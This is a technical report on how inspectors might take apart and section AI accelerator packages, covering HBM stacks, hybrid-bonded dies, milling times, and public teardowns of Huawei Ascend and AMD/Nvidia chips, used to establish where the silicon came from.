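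Heating a stack can alter evidence even if it successfully separates the dies. *Recent Applications of Focused Ion Beam–Scanning Electron Microscopy in Advanced Packaging*, a 2025 review, cites experiments in which longer heating made the copper in TSVs stick out farther and its grains grow larger. An inspector who wants to use the copper's structure as evidence should examine an unheated stack. Heat can also bend the stack. Huang, Tsai and colleagues measured and simulated the warpage of stacked DRAM packages from room temperature to 260 °C in *Warpage, stresses and KOZ of 3D TSV DRAM package during manufacturing processes*. An operator melting the solder in a stack would have to heat it through this range.

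The published HBM experiments described here grind or cut the stack instead of separating its dies. TechInsights extracted an SK hynix DRAM die from an HBM3 stack to study its layout, but a laboratory can obtain one die by grinding away the others, so this does not show that anyone can separate a whole stack. Until someone demonstrates this, an inspector should not plan on recovering every die intact.

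### Vertical sections

Cutting down through the stack avoids having to separate the dies. The operator uses X-ray images to choose a line through the microbumps and TSVs, removes the material on one side of it and polishes the exposed face. An electron microscope then shows the edge of every die at once.

A vertical section shows the number of dies, the spacing of the joints, how thick the dies and gaps are, and which way the dies face. An operator needs to know this before grinding a second stack. A FIB can smooth a small part of the face for closer study. The 2025 review explains that a FIB cut through a TSV reveals voids and cracks and shows how evenly copper fills the hole. X-ray spectroscopy in the same microscope can identify the metals. A vertical face does not show the arrangement of memory blocks, because each circuit layer appears only as a line.

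ZEISS says a mechanically ground cross-section is accurate to about 15 µm and takes two days or more. The TSVs in the HBM2 stack that Chalise and Cahill scanned were about 10 µm wide, so grinding alone could miss a whole row.

Commercial laboratories combine cross-sections with other methods. TechInsights used X-rays, cross-sections, electron microscopy and layer removal to analyze a twelve-die stack from an Nvidia accelerator.

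### Diagonal sections

Tilting the cut spreads each layer over a wider strip. If a flat cut makes an angle *θ* with the dies, a layer of thickness *t* appears as a strip of width:

strip width = *t* ÷ sin *θ*

A 90° cut exposes each layer as a strip as wide as the layer is thick. At 30° the strip is twice as wide, so a 50 µm die appears 100 µm wide and a 1 µm wiring layer appears 2 µm wide. At 5° the wiring layer spreads over about 11 µm, enough to show a little of its pattern. But a 5° cut has to run 8.2 mm sideways, most of the width of the die, to pass through a 720 µm stack.

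The cut also exposes a strip from a different part of each die. In a 30° cut through the same stack, the top and bottom strips are about 1.2 mm apart horizontally. If all the DRAM dies share one design, an inspector can see several parts of that design in one cut. Checking whether one die differs from the rest would require comparing the same part of each die, which takes several parallel cuts.

Taking many such cuts is called serial sectioning. Lin and Landin explain in *Innovative failure analysis solutions for advanced packaging* that the ion beam removes a thin slice, the electron microscope photographs the new surface, and the process repeats. Software then combines the photographs into a three-dimensional model.

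*2D and 3D Metrology and Failure Analysis for High Bandwidth Memory Package* (2023) reports the main experiment on HBM. The researchers cut an HBM package with xenon and argon plasma focused ion beams, which remove material faster than the older gallium beams. They made single sections and three-dimensional reconstructions, and introduced diagonal serial sectioning at the scale of a whole package. McClendon and Mullen's companion video, *3D Reconstruction of High Bandwidth Memory Package* (2023), presents the automated version of the slicing.

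This study used HBM itself, so it is more relevant than the experiments on ordinary stacks. However, all five researchers listed in ASM International's *Microscopy Analysis and Materials Characterization* (2023) worked for Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells plasma FIBs. The study supports the claim that an operator can section an HBM package diagonally, but an independent laboratory would need to show how long the cut takes and how often it succeeds.

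Thermo Fisher Scientific also describes diagonal milling for 3D NAND, a type of flash memory with many layers of cells in a single die. The beam cuts a face at more than 28° while the microscope photographs the cells along it. The layers are far thinner than the dies in an HBM stack and have no solder or polymer between them, so the cutting times would not apply to HBM.

TechInsights also uses bevels, which are surfaces ground at a shallow angle. Its *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* includes images of a bevel and a vertical section, along with the layout of the whole die. The bevel shows the order of the layers, while exposing the die over its full area reveals the layout.

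### Laser and ion-beam cutting times

Cutting a section can take minutes or months, depending on the tool. In a 2020 article, engineers at ZEISS compared a femtosecond laser, which vaporizes material with extremely short pulses, with two types of focused ion beam (FIB). By their figures, removing half a cubic millimeter of silicon takes four minutes with the laser, two days with a xenon plasma FIB and fifteen days with a gallium FIB.

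Those times are too short for 0.5 mm³. At the article's removal rates, they fit a cube 0.5 mm on each side, which has a volume of only 0.125 mm³. Removing 0.5 mm³ would take about four times as long. The table covers both volumes and a hypothetical trench across a memory stack, 10 mm long, 0.5 mm wide and 0.72 mm deep. It treats the whole trench as silicon, although part of it would be polymer and metal.

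| Tool | Removal rate (µm³ per second) | Published time for 0.5 mm³ | Time for 0.5 mm³ at the listed rate | Time for the 3.6 mm³ trench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femtosecond laser | 540,000 | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Xenon plasma FIB | 670 | 2 days | 8.6 days | 62 days |
| Gallium FIB | 100 | 15 days | 58 days | 14 months |

The error does not change the ranking. At these rates, the laser is about 800 times faster than the plasma FIB and 5,400 times faster than the gallium FIB. But ZEISS sells a machine that combines a laser with a gallium FIB, so it has an interest in the comparison. The ion-beam rates came from an earlier publication, and newer machines may be faster.

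The engineers also tested their machine on a 3D package, though not on HBM, to reach a 5 µm void in a microbump under a die 725 µm thick. The laser removed about 0.8 mm³ and smoothed the face in 29 minutes, and the gallium beam finished a strip 110 µm wide in another 22 minutes. Removing 0.8 mm³ should take about 25 minutes at the listed rate, so the test result is closer to the corrected times than to the published ones.

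Plasma FIBs are still practical for small volumes. A column of an HBM stack 0.1 mm square and 0.72 mm high would take about three hours to mill at the rate in the table, plus the time for photographs. Milling an entire 10.5 × 9.5 mm stack would take more than three years. Serial sectioning can therefore show a few joints in every die in great detail, but it is too slow to record the whole layout.

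Laser cutting leaves a thin layer of damaged material. ZEISS puts its depth at less than 1 µm under good conditions. *Correlative Laser–FIB/SEM Workflows for Metrology, Inspection, and Characterization of Advanced Microelectronics Packaging*, by Mohammadi Anaei, May and colleagues, reports less than about 150 nm in typical measurements. They cut sections millimeters wide, but in advanced packages other than HBM, and some of them work for Tescan, which makes the laser system. Either depth is small next to a microbump, but a micrometer of damage could obscure a circuit's fine structure, so the operator would still need the ion beam for the parts that matter most.

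An accelerator usually has several memory stacks, so the operator can use more than one of these methods. If X-ray images suggest that the stacks are alike, it would make sense to section one with a laser first and use the thicknesses measured there to set the grinding depths for the next.

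## Bonding experiments and what they imply for taking hybrid-bonded dies apart

Memory stacks have a layer of polymer between their dies that plasma or acid can remove. Some accelerators also contain logic dies joined by hybrid bonds, which leave no such layer. Companies have published a lot about making these bonds but little about undoing them, so much of what follows about disassembly is inferred from how the bonds form.

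### How a hybrid bond forms

*Hybrid & Fusion Bonding* (Pleschke and Dragoi, 2026) describes the process for whole wafers. Pleschke and Dragoi work for EV Group, an Austrian company that makes bonding machines.

1. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until the insulator, usually silicon dioxide, has a roughness below 0.5 nm. Polishing leaves the copper pads 3–5 nm lower than the insulator around them.
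2. A plasma activates one or both surfaces and leaves molecules such as water just below them. These help the insulators fuse later at about 400 °C instead of more than 1,000 °C.
3. The machine brings the surfaces together in ordinary air and presses gently at one point, usually the center. The bond then spreads outward on its own and pushes out the air. At this stage only weak forces between molecules hold the insulators together, as Woychik and colleagues explain.
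4. An oven heats the pair to 300–400 °C for one to two hours, a step called annealing. The insulators fuse, the copper pads expand until they meet and join, and the bond reaches its full strength.

Pleschke and Dragoi estimate that copper rises about 1 nm per micrometer of thickness for every 50 °C of heating. A pad 1 µm thick would therefore rise about 6 nm between 25 and 325 °C, enough to close the gap. Reheating a finished part expands the copper again, which presses the pads together instead of loosening them.

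The finished bond has no solder to melt and no gap to hold underfill. Hydrofluoric acid would attack the bond's silicon dioxide, but as it spread along the bond it would probably ruin the similar insulation in the wiring on both sides before it freed the dies.

### Adeia's rework experiments

Adeia, a California company that licenses hybrid bonding technology, has found ways to remove a die between the room-temperature contact and the anneal. The methods are meant to save manufacturers money, because a factory that finds a bad die after bonding usually discards the whole assembly. Adeia (2026) presented the work at the Electronic Components and Technology Conference in May.

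Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration* describes two methods. In the first, a thin blade enters at the die's edge and starts to separate the die from the wafer. The tool lifts the die with a slight rotation, without touching the wafer, and a vacuum catcher takes the die as soon as it comes free.

In the second method, the operator glues a metal stud to the back of the die with a temporary adhesive, and a precision mechanism pulls the stud straight up. The pulling force and stud size depend on the die's thickness and area. On a thin die, the stud covers much of the back to keep the silicon rigid and prevent cracks.

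With both methods, the separation starts in one place and travels across the die, like tape peeling off a surface, so the tool never has to break the whole bond at once.

The bond grows stronger with time and warmth, so according to Adeia these methods work for only seven days at room temperature, or a month or more at −20 °C. After removing a die, a factory can bond a new one in the same place with its standard process. About 95–100% of the reworked structures passed electrical tests, similar to the yield from first-time bonding.

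Adeia says the methods worked on a wide range of die sizes and thicknesses without damaging the die, the wafer or nearby structures, and left no particles. Its summary does not give the number of dies tested, their dimensions or the pull forces. The company also profits when manufacturers adopt hybrid bonding, so results from an independent laboratory would be more convincing.

An inspector can treat the bond as good evidence that the company that did the bonding put those two dies together, because the methods in these experiments would not let somebody swap a die in a finished product. A clean bond does not prove that the dies were together from the first attempt, since a factory could replace a die before the anneal and leave little trace.

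### Trying to separate annealed dies

The manufacturer has already annealed the hybrid bonds in every finished accelerator, so these parts are past Adeia's window. Cold storage slows the strengthening of a fresh bond but does not reverse it, so freezing a finished part would not help.

Adeia's report makes the general claim that annealed dies cannot be separated without damage, but it describes no attempt to separate them. Measurements of the bond make the claim plausible. *Thermal conductance across bonded SiOx-SiOx interfaces in hybrid bonding process* (2026) describes tests of heat flow across annealed silicon oxide. The interface resisted heat no more than about 10 nm of solid material would, and electron microscope images showed no voids, so a blade would have no obvious place to enter.

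Laboratories break annealed bonds to measure their strength. In a double cantilever beam test, the technician pries apart the ends of a bonded strip and measures the energy needed to lengthen the crack. *Structural characterization and bonding energy analysis for plasma-activated bonding of SiCN films* (2025) simulates this kind of fracture atom by atom for silicon carbonitride, an insulator used in some hybrid bonds. The simulation covers only the insulating film, so it cannot predict what would happen in a processor with copper pads and many layers of wiring.

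A crack between two bonded dies would tend to follow the weakest path, which might lead out of the bond and through one die's wiring. A manufacturer would have to discard the part, but an inspector might still learn something from the torn layers. The crack could also shatter a thin die. These bonding studies do not test either outcome on a finished accelerator, so an inspector should try prying dies apart only on a spare.

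### Reading both dies from one specimen

An analyst who cannot separate the dies can cut a section through both or remove one to reach the other. A section shows the size and alignment of the bond pads and which way each die faces. In *Exploring Cu-Cu hybrid bonding failure mechanisms under current stress*, Lin and Polomoff (2026) used a focused ion beam (FIB) to study bonded copper pads and the wiring next to them in three dimensions. *Correlative X-ray Nanotomography and FIB-SEM Microscopy for Hybrid Bond Failure Analysis* (2025) combines FIB cutting with fine X-ray scans. Both methods examine small regions, so they are better for identifying the bonding process than the design of a whole die.

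Removing one die reveals much more of the layout. The order in which the layers appear depends on which way the dies face. A die's face is the side with its circuits. In the table, the upper die is assumed to face down.

| Order from the top | Face-to-face pair | Face-to-back pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper die's silicon | Upper die's silicon |
| 2 | Upper die's transistors | Upper die's transistors |
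| 3 | Upper die's wiring, finest layers first | Upper die's wiring, finest layers first |
| 4 | Bond pads | Bond pads |
| 5 | Lower die's wiring, coarsest layers first | Lower die's thinned silicon, with TSVs |
| 6 | Lower die's transistors | Lower die's transistors |
| 7 | Lower die's silicon | Lower die's wiring, finest layers first |

To read a face-to-face pair, the operator removes the upper die from its back side, as with a logic die on an interposer, and photographs each layer down to the bond pads. Below the pads, the lower die's wiring layers appear in the same order as on a single die examined from the front, so one specimen can in principle yield both layouts. If the operator stops at the pads, the lower die survives.

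Published work supports parts of this procedure. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the layers of a whole chip from the back with a chemically assisted FIB. It does not show that the same process can continue through a bond into a second die.

The bond should at least support the dies during grinding. Pleschke and Dragoi explain that earlier wafer pairs, joined only at metal pads covering less than 10–15% of their area, often broke when manufacturers thinned them. Hybrid bonds cover the whole surface and survive grinding. Woychik and colleagues show a bonded stack of eight wafers, each 14 µm thick.

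Uneven removal is a bigger problem. Suppose each die has 10 µm of wiring and the removal rate varies by 5% across the surface. After removing the wiring of both dies, 20 µm in total, the depth would vary by 1 µm. If the lower die's finest wiring layers are 0.1 µm thick, the exposed surface could cross ten of them at once. The operator would have to correct the unevenness along the way.

Working from both sides would reduce this problem. The operator could photograph the upper die's transistors and finest wiring, fix that side to a flat carrier and turn the pair over. Removing the lower die's silicon would then expose its transistors and finest wiring before the errors build up. The coarse wiring and the bond would stay in the middle, in a layer perhaps 20 µm thick that would need the carrier for support.

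Failure analysts already examine some stacked image sensors from below. *Chip Scale Packaged, Stacked Imaging Sensor Functional Failure Analysis Through Chip Repackaging* (2026) explains that the pixel die blocks the view of the logic die underneath, so the analyst has to expose the logic die's silicon from its back. This approach might also work for photographing both dies of a bonded accelerator, but that is an inference from image sensors, and an operator should practice on a spare bonded pair.

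A face-to-back pair may be easier to read from one side. The operator reaches a second layer of silicon below the bond pads, and a selective etch can remove it and stop at the oxide beneath. If the surface is uneven by 1 µm and the etch removes silicon 100 times faster than oxide, the unevenness in the oxide will be only about 0.01 µm. The etch therefore levels the surface again just before the operator reaches the lower die's transistors, although the TSVs are left standing and have to be polished down.

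Some newer dies also have power wiring on their backs. The operator would have to photograph and remove those layers before reaching the transistors, which would reduce the advantage of starting from the back.

### Accelerators with hybrid bonds at the end of 2026

Manufacturers use hybrid bonds in logic stacks but not yet in commercial HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC has reduced the spacing between bonds from 9 to 6 µm and plans to reach 4.5 µm by 2029. Desktop and server processors also use hybrid bonding.

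AMD is the main example of hybrid bonding among accelerators. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* describes up to eight compute dies bonded on top of four input/output dies, which sit on a CoWoS interposer beside eight memory stacks. TechInsights identified the manufacturing process and mapped the circuit blocks, so hybrid bonding does not prevent a commercial laboratory from reading a logic die. These results do not show that TechInsights recovered both the upper and lower dies from one specimen.

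*The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* (Vardaman, 2025) reports that AMD's MI325 uses the same bonding technology. AMD puts the compute dies on top, nearest the heat sink, so an operator working from above will reach them first.

The newer MI455X has four compute dies bonded to each of two larger dies that carry cache and internal connections (Tom's Hardware, *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*). An operator who removed these stacks from the interposer would have two solid units of five dies each. AMD has launched the product (AMD, 2026). Mujtaba reported in *AMD CEO Shows Off Worlds First 2nm Chips* that it was in production and that AMD expected to ship it in the second half of 2026.

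Broadcom offers a face-to-face design to companies that want custom accelerators. Its hybrid bonds join the upper metal layers of two logic dies directly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs*. Signals between the dies do not have to pass through TSVs, which allows more connections. In 2026, TSMC presented figures of about 14,000 signals per square millimeter for face-to-face bonding and about 1,500 for face-to-back stacking with TSVs.

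Broadcom (2026) announced in February that it had begun shipping the first 2 nm compute chip built this way. Converge Digest reports that the customer is Fujitsu and that Broadcom expected to ship more products based on the design in the second half of the year.

### Plans for hybrid-bonded memory

SK hynix has built a memory stack with hybrid bonds but does not yet sell one. In *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack*, Zafar reports that Kim Jong-hoon of SK hynix said the company had verified a stack of twelve dies. Kim would not disclose the yield but said the company was still working to raise it enough for mass production. Samsung has demonstrated a sixteen-die version, according to Vardaman.

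| Memory | Joints between DRAM dies | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix HBM4, 12 dies | Microbumps with molded underfill | In mass production |
| SK hynix HBM4, 16 dies | Microbumps with molded underfill | Customers were testing it in August |
| SK hynix HBM4E | No hybrid bonds expected | In development |
| SK hynix HBM5 | Hybrid bonds possible | In development |

The HBM4 and HBM4E entries are based on an August talk by SK hynix's Jaesik Lee, covered in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026). Lee did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, which makes HBM5 the earliest likely generation. Samsung had committed in 2025 to hybrid bonding for HBM4, but the industry then allowed taller stacks. Zafar (2026), in *Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade*, reports that Samsung and SK hynix might therefore postpone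 hybrid bonding.

In September, another SK hynix manager said the company would not adopt hybrid bonding without a yield of 90–98% and a lifespan of three to five years, according to *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026), an article in the Korean business newspaper 헤럴드경제 미주판. If that yield applies to a whole stack of sixteen DRAM dies on a base die, even 90% requires each of the sixteen bonds to succeed 99.3% of the time.

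The same article says the industry expects hybrid bonds in either sixteen-die HBM4E or twenty-die HBM5. The HBM4E date conflicts with Lee's statement, at least for SK hynix. *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that process control and cost may delay adoption further, so HBM5 could also arrive without hybrid bonds.

Hybrid-bonded memory may appear outside HBM first. *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) describes a Taiwanese company's plan to ship DRAM bonded directly to a processor in 2027.

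If hybrid bonds reach HBM, an operator will probably have to give up lifting the dies apart. Grinding down through the stack might become easier, though, because there would be no microbumps or polymer to remove and a solid bond would support each thin die. But thin silicon could crack over a void, and Vardaman reports that some companies found voids in the lowest dies of a stack that were not there when they placed those dies. The operator should therefore look for voids with acoustic microscopy before grinding and check again as the stack gets thinner.

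## Published teardowns of AI accelerators

Most of the experiments described so far tested one step at a time. Commercial teardown companies combine the steps and sell a report. Outsiders usually see only a summary or a news story. An inspector should therefore read each teardown as a case report about a few specimens. How much weight it deserves depends on how many specimens the analysts opened, where they got them and how much of the evidence others can check.

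The most consequential cases involve Ascend accelerators from the Chinese company Huawei. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) explains that US export controls apply to TSMC because its factories use US technology. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, when the rules changed. A TSMC die in an Ascend package could be lawful if TSMC had delivered it before then, but a later one could be evidence of a violation, so the die's date and supply route mattered as much as its maker.

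### The Ascend 910B

TSMC made the compute die of Huawei's original Ascend 910. Observers widely believed that SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, made the die of its successor, the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compares photographs of both dies by Kurnalsalts. The older die measures 14.6 × 31.25 mm and has 32 AI cores. The newer one measures 21.32 × 31.22 mm, 46% more area, but appears to have only 25 cores. Tom's Hardware thought SMIC's process might fit fewer transistors into the same area, and considered it unlikely that Huawei had instead greatly enlarged its cores.

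In October 2024, TechInsights reported that TSMC had made the processor die in Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card. TechInsights had bought one of the cards and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. SMIC had copied an earlier 7 nm process from TSMC, which could make the two manufacturers' chips hard to tell apart, but TechInsights had previously identified SMIC as the maker of a Huawei phone processor.

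The photographs were good evidence that the 910B was a new design, but they did not show who made it. Tom's Hardware assumed SMIC did and attributed the larger area to SMIC's process, but area also depends on the design. If TSMC made both dies, the difference in size is more likely due to a redesign.

At the time, heise online gave three possible explanations. Huawei might have used chips it had stored since 2020, TSMC might still have been supplying it directly or through another company, or SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone expected. *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, from Tom's Hardware, also suggested a stockpile of the original Ascend 910, or a US export license. Stored 910s cannot explain the finding, because the photographs show a different die.

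Tom's Hardware thought it impossible for Huawei to get such a complex design past TSMC through an intermediary. Heise online thought it possible only if Huawei had extensively redesigned the chip, which is consistent with the photographs. Within days, The Edge Malaysia carried a Reuters report that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Two people familiar with the matter said Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one in the 910B. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, and Reuters could not determine how the chip had reached Huawei's product.

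### The Ascend 910C

The next model, the 910C, combines two 910B dies in one package. TechInsights (2025) announced on August 25 that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses, which it released to subscribers. In October, TechInsights said it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples also contained HBM2E, an older generation of stacked memory.

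A repost of the full Bloomberg story, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that Samsung's and SK hynix's memory came from two different samples, so opening only one would have missed a supplier. TSMC said in the story that the dies appeared to be the ones "analyzed by this organization in October of 2024", and that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. SK hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said it followed US export rules and had no business relationship with the companies named in those rules. Huawei did not respond during a weeklong holiday.

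TSMC's reply is stronger evidence that it made the die than anything TechInsights has published. TSMC had good reason to dispute the finding, since the die exposed it to a large penalty. But it treated the chip as its own product, so the die is very unlikely to be a close copy made by SMIC. In the statements Bloomberg quoted, neither memory maker disputed the identification.

Huawei might have bought the memory before the 2020 restrictions, or another buyer might have passed it on later. The United States did not restrict sales of HBM2 and newer memory to China as a whole until late 2024.

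### Conflicting accounts of date and route

News and forum accounts give different dates for the TSMC dies. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* reports that TSMC traced them to wafers from before September 2020. However, TSMC did not date the wafers in the statement that Bloomberg quoted, but said it had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. A SemiWiki forum post says the dies were made in October 2024, which is when TechInsights analyzed the 910B.

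The US House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that Huawei obtained the dies through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024. This is more plausible, because TSMC said it has halted manufacturing since October 2024, which implies that production continued until about then. But the committee cited the research company SemiAnalysis, not investigators' records. It also wrote that TechInsights had examined the 910C by October 2024, ten months before TechInsights announced its first analyses.

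The starting date is less certain. Heise online mentions unofficial reports that Huawei had sold systems with the 910B to large Chinese cloud companies since 2022. If so, the earliest systems must have contained dies from an earlier delivery or another maker.

Accounts also conflict over TSMC's response. Tom's Hardware first reported that TSMC had discovered an attempt to order the chip through a proxy and refused the work. *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024), an AFP story in Fortune, then reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to a customer after TSMC-made chips had gone to Huawei. TSMC said it had contacted the US government proactively, but Tom's Hardware later added, citing Reuters, that it had done so only after TechInsights published its findings.

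The official record is more cautious than much of the press coverage. TSMC's 2024 annual report says a customer's chip "might have been diverted" to a restricted company or used in that company's product. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted trade with Sophgo and related companies in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), partly because they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, goes further, describing the chip as "illegally incorporated" into Huawei's processor.

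| Source | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's annual report | TSMC made a chip for a customer that may have reached a restricted company | The customer's name, the dates or the number of dies |
| TSMC's reply on the 910C | The die was the type TechInsights had examined in 2024, and production had stopped | When production began |
| Bureau of Industry and Security's listing | The US government considered Sophgo a diversion risk | That Sophgo had delivered the dies to Huawei, or when |
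| SK hynix's reply | The company did not deal with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions | When it made the stacks, or who supplied them |
| Samsung's reply | The company had no business with the restricted companies | When it made the stacks, or who supplied them |

Estimates of the total number of dies also come from outside the teardowns. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's order and that they had probably gone to Huawei. SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's stockpile at 2.9 million dies. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote more cautiously of "potentially millions" of chips in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

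Some accounts report a possible penalty as fact. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, because the rules allow up to twice the value of the transactions. Notebookcheck later reported that TSMC had already been fined $1 billion for the leak. In August 2026, the House committee still called the penalty "potential". It valued the wafers at about $500 million, which is consistent with a maximum fine of about $1 billion.

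An analyst could not have learned from the silicon how the dies reached Huawei. TSMC makes chips for design companies whose products often end up in other firms' devices, such as the Qualcomm and MediaTek chips in Xiaomi phones (Taipei Times, 2025). A die that Sophgo ordered and passed to Huawei would look the same as one that Huawei had ordered directly. TechInsights identified TSMC from the die, and the matching order pointed to Sophgo. Tracing the dies from Sophgo to Huawei would require shipping, payment or company records, which the public evidence does not include.

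### Memory stacks from AMD and Nvidia accelerators

TechInsights also analyzes accelerators whose makers are undisputed, and this work gives a better idea of what a laboratory routinely measures. The table uses TechInsights' public summaries: *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X HBM Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) and a page on the Micron stack from Nvidia's HGX B300.

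| Accelerator | Memory | DRAM dies per stack | Other public details |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | Samsung HBM3 | 12 | Solder microbumps; thinner DRAM dies than in Samsung's HBM2E |
| AMD MI350X | Samsung HBM3E | 12, plus a base die | Thinner DRAM dies than in Samsung's HBM3 |
| Nvidia HGX B300 | Micron HBM3E | 12, plus a base die | 24-gigabit dies made with Micron's 1β process; 36 gigabytes per stack |

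The 36 gigabytes listed for the Micron stack matches its twelve 24-gigabit dies, which hold 288 gigabits in total. The two Samsung summaries are harder to reconcile. TechInsights writes that thinner dies in the MI350X's memory allowed more dies per stack than in Samsung's HBM3, but it also counted twelve DRAM dies in the HBM3 from the MI300X. It may have been comparing the newer stack with a shorter version of HBM3, but the public text does not specify.

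The full report on the Micron stack covers everything from the interposer connection to the top of the memory. TechInsights measured the joint pitch and TSV density and examined the bonding materials, the underfill chemistry and how the manufacturer cut the dies from the wafer (dicing). An inspector could compare all of these with a reference part, but would have to examine the underfill and dicing marks early, because plasma destroys the underfill and rough grinding at a die's edge can remove the marks.

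This was the first Micron HBM that TechInsights had analyzed, so the company had no earlier Micron stack of its own for comparison. The stack was well documented, though, because it came from an ASRock server that TechInsights had run and benchmarked before taking it apart. An inspectorate building a reference collection would want parts with a similar history, because a mislabeled reference would introduce the same error into every later comparison.

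### How much an outsider can check

The Ascend findings are based on few known specimens. Heise online describes one 910B card, and public accounts of the 910C do not give the number of samples. Bloomberg limited its conclusion to "at least some" of Huawei's processors, but the House Select Committee on China (2025) applied the finding to the whole product, writing that the evidence suggested the 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea, not China.

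An analyst who opens only a few packages can easily miss a second die maker. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, three packages chosen at random would still contain only TSMC dies one time in eight. Packages from a single seller are even less informative because they may all come from the same production batch.

The parts under one product name can also change over time. SemiAnalysis estimated a supply of 2.9 million dies, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per package, and expected it to last through 2025. A 910C from 2026 could therefore contain dies from another maker, and an inspector would need to open one to find out.

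The public accounts of the specimens do not name the sellers or earlier owners. TechInsights bought the 910B card but wrote only that it had "received" the 910C. Swapping a die inside a finished package would be difficult, but a reseller could put a different package on a card or change its label. This was a particular concern with the 910B, because Huawei denied that the product existed and heise online found no official documentation for the chip or the card. TSMC's later reply makes a mix-up less likely.

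Most of the images are also private. TechInsights sells its detailed reports, so the public cannot compare its pictures of the 910B with those from Kurnalsalts. An inspectorate could pay for access, but it would need permission to show the images to the other side in a dispute.

TechInsights' public material does not give an error rate for identifying a die's maker. To measure one, somebody would have to send a laboratory dies of known origin without revealing the makers, then count the wrong answers. The test would need to be fairly large, because a laboratory that is wrong 26% of the time would still identify ten dies in a row correctly about one time in twenty. TSMC's reply confirms one identification after the fact, which is not enough to estimate a rate.

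A second laboratory could repeat some of the work. SemiAnalysis opened a laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon, in June 2026 to compete with TechInsights, according to Tom's Hardware. Its first published teardown covered the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC. The laboratory measured a spacing of 32.5 nm between the finest metal lines, which a photograph of the whole die would not show. A phone processor has no HBM or large interposer, so this teardown does not show whether the laboratory can take apart an accelerator.

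Huawei's newer accelerator, the Ascend 950, would be a useful test for both companies. Epoch AI describes two dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with about 665 mm² in the 910C, and expects Huawei to depend much more on SMIC. It suggests Huawei chose smaller dies because larger ones are more likely to contain a defect, especially with a less mature process. That explanation is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about who makes the dies, and a similar assumption about the 910B did not hold for the card TechInsights opened. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), published in October, examines the architecture and speed of one version, the 950PR. Benchmarks cannot identify who made the silicon, and no teardown that does so appears to have been public by early December.

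## Which evidence of origin survives each step

The Ascend teardowns identified the maker of the processor dies but left their dates and supply route in doubt. An inspector should therefore split the question of origin into five separate questions, because evidence that settles one may not help with the others.

| Question | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which company made the die? | Dimensions and materials of the transistors and wiring; a stored maker code | Competing processes can be similar |
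| Which design is it? | Circuit layout; marks in the metal layers | The same design can come from more than one factory |
| Which fab (chip factory) or production line? | A stored fab or location code; electrical measurements | Only the maker may know what the code means |
| When? | Date code on the package; stored date or lot number | The package may be much newer than the die |
| By what route did it reach the package? | Lot and serial numbers matched to company records; traces of dicing and assembly | The companies hold the records |

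Several companies can be involved in producing one package. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (Noor, Kottur and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the designer of a chiplet, the foundry that makes it and the integrator that packages it. AMD, for example, works with TSMC, ASE and Tongfu Microelectronics on advanced packaging, so an inspector who recognizes an AMD design still does not know which company assembled it.

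### Marks on the lid and substrate

An inspector can read the outside marks with a camera. Most of Micron's component marks include the year and week, the device version and the die revision, and some also have a unique laser-engraved number. Manufacturers often put square dot codes on lids and substrates, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*. An inspector with access to the manufacturer's database can use such a code to find the record of a single package.

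Markings on the outside of a package are weak evidence of who made the die. SMIC made Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor, while TSMC made the earlier Kirin 9000 series. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* notes that the two have different numbers after the letters GFCV in their markings. Without Huawei's key to those numbers, a reader could not have told from them that the manufacturer had changed.

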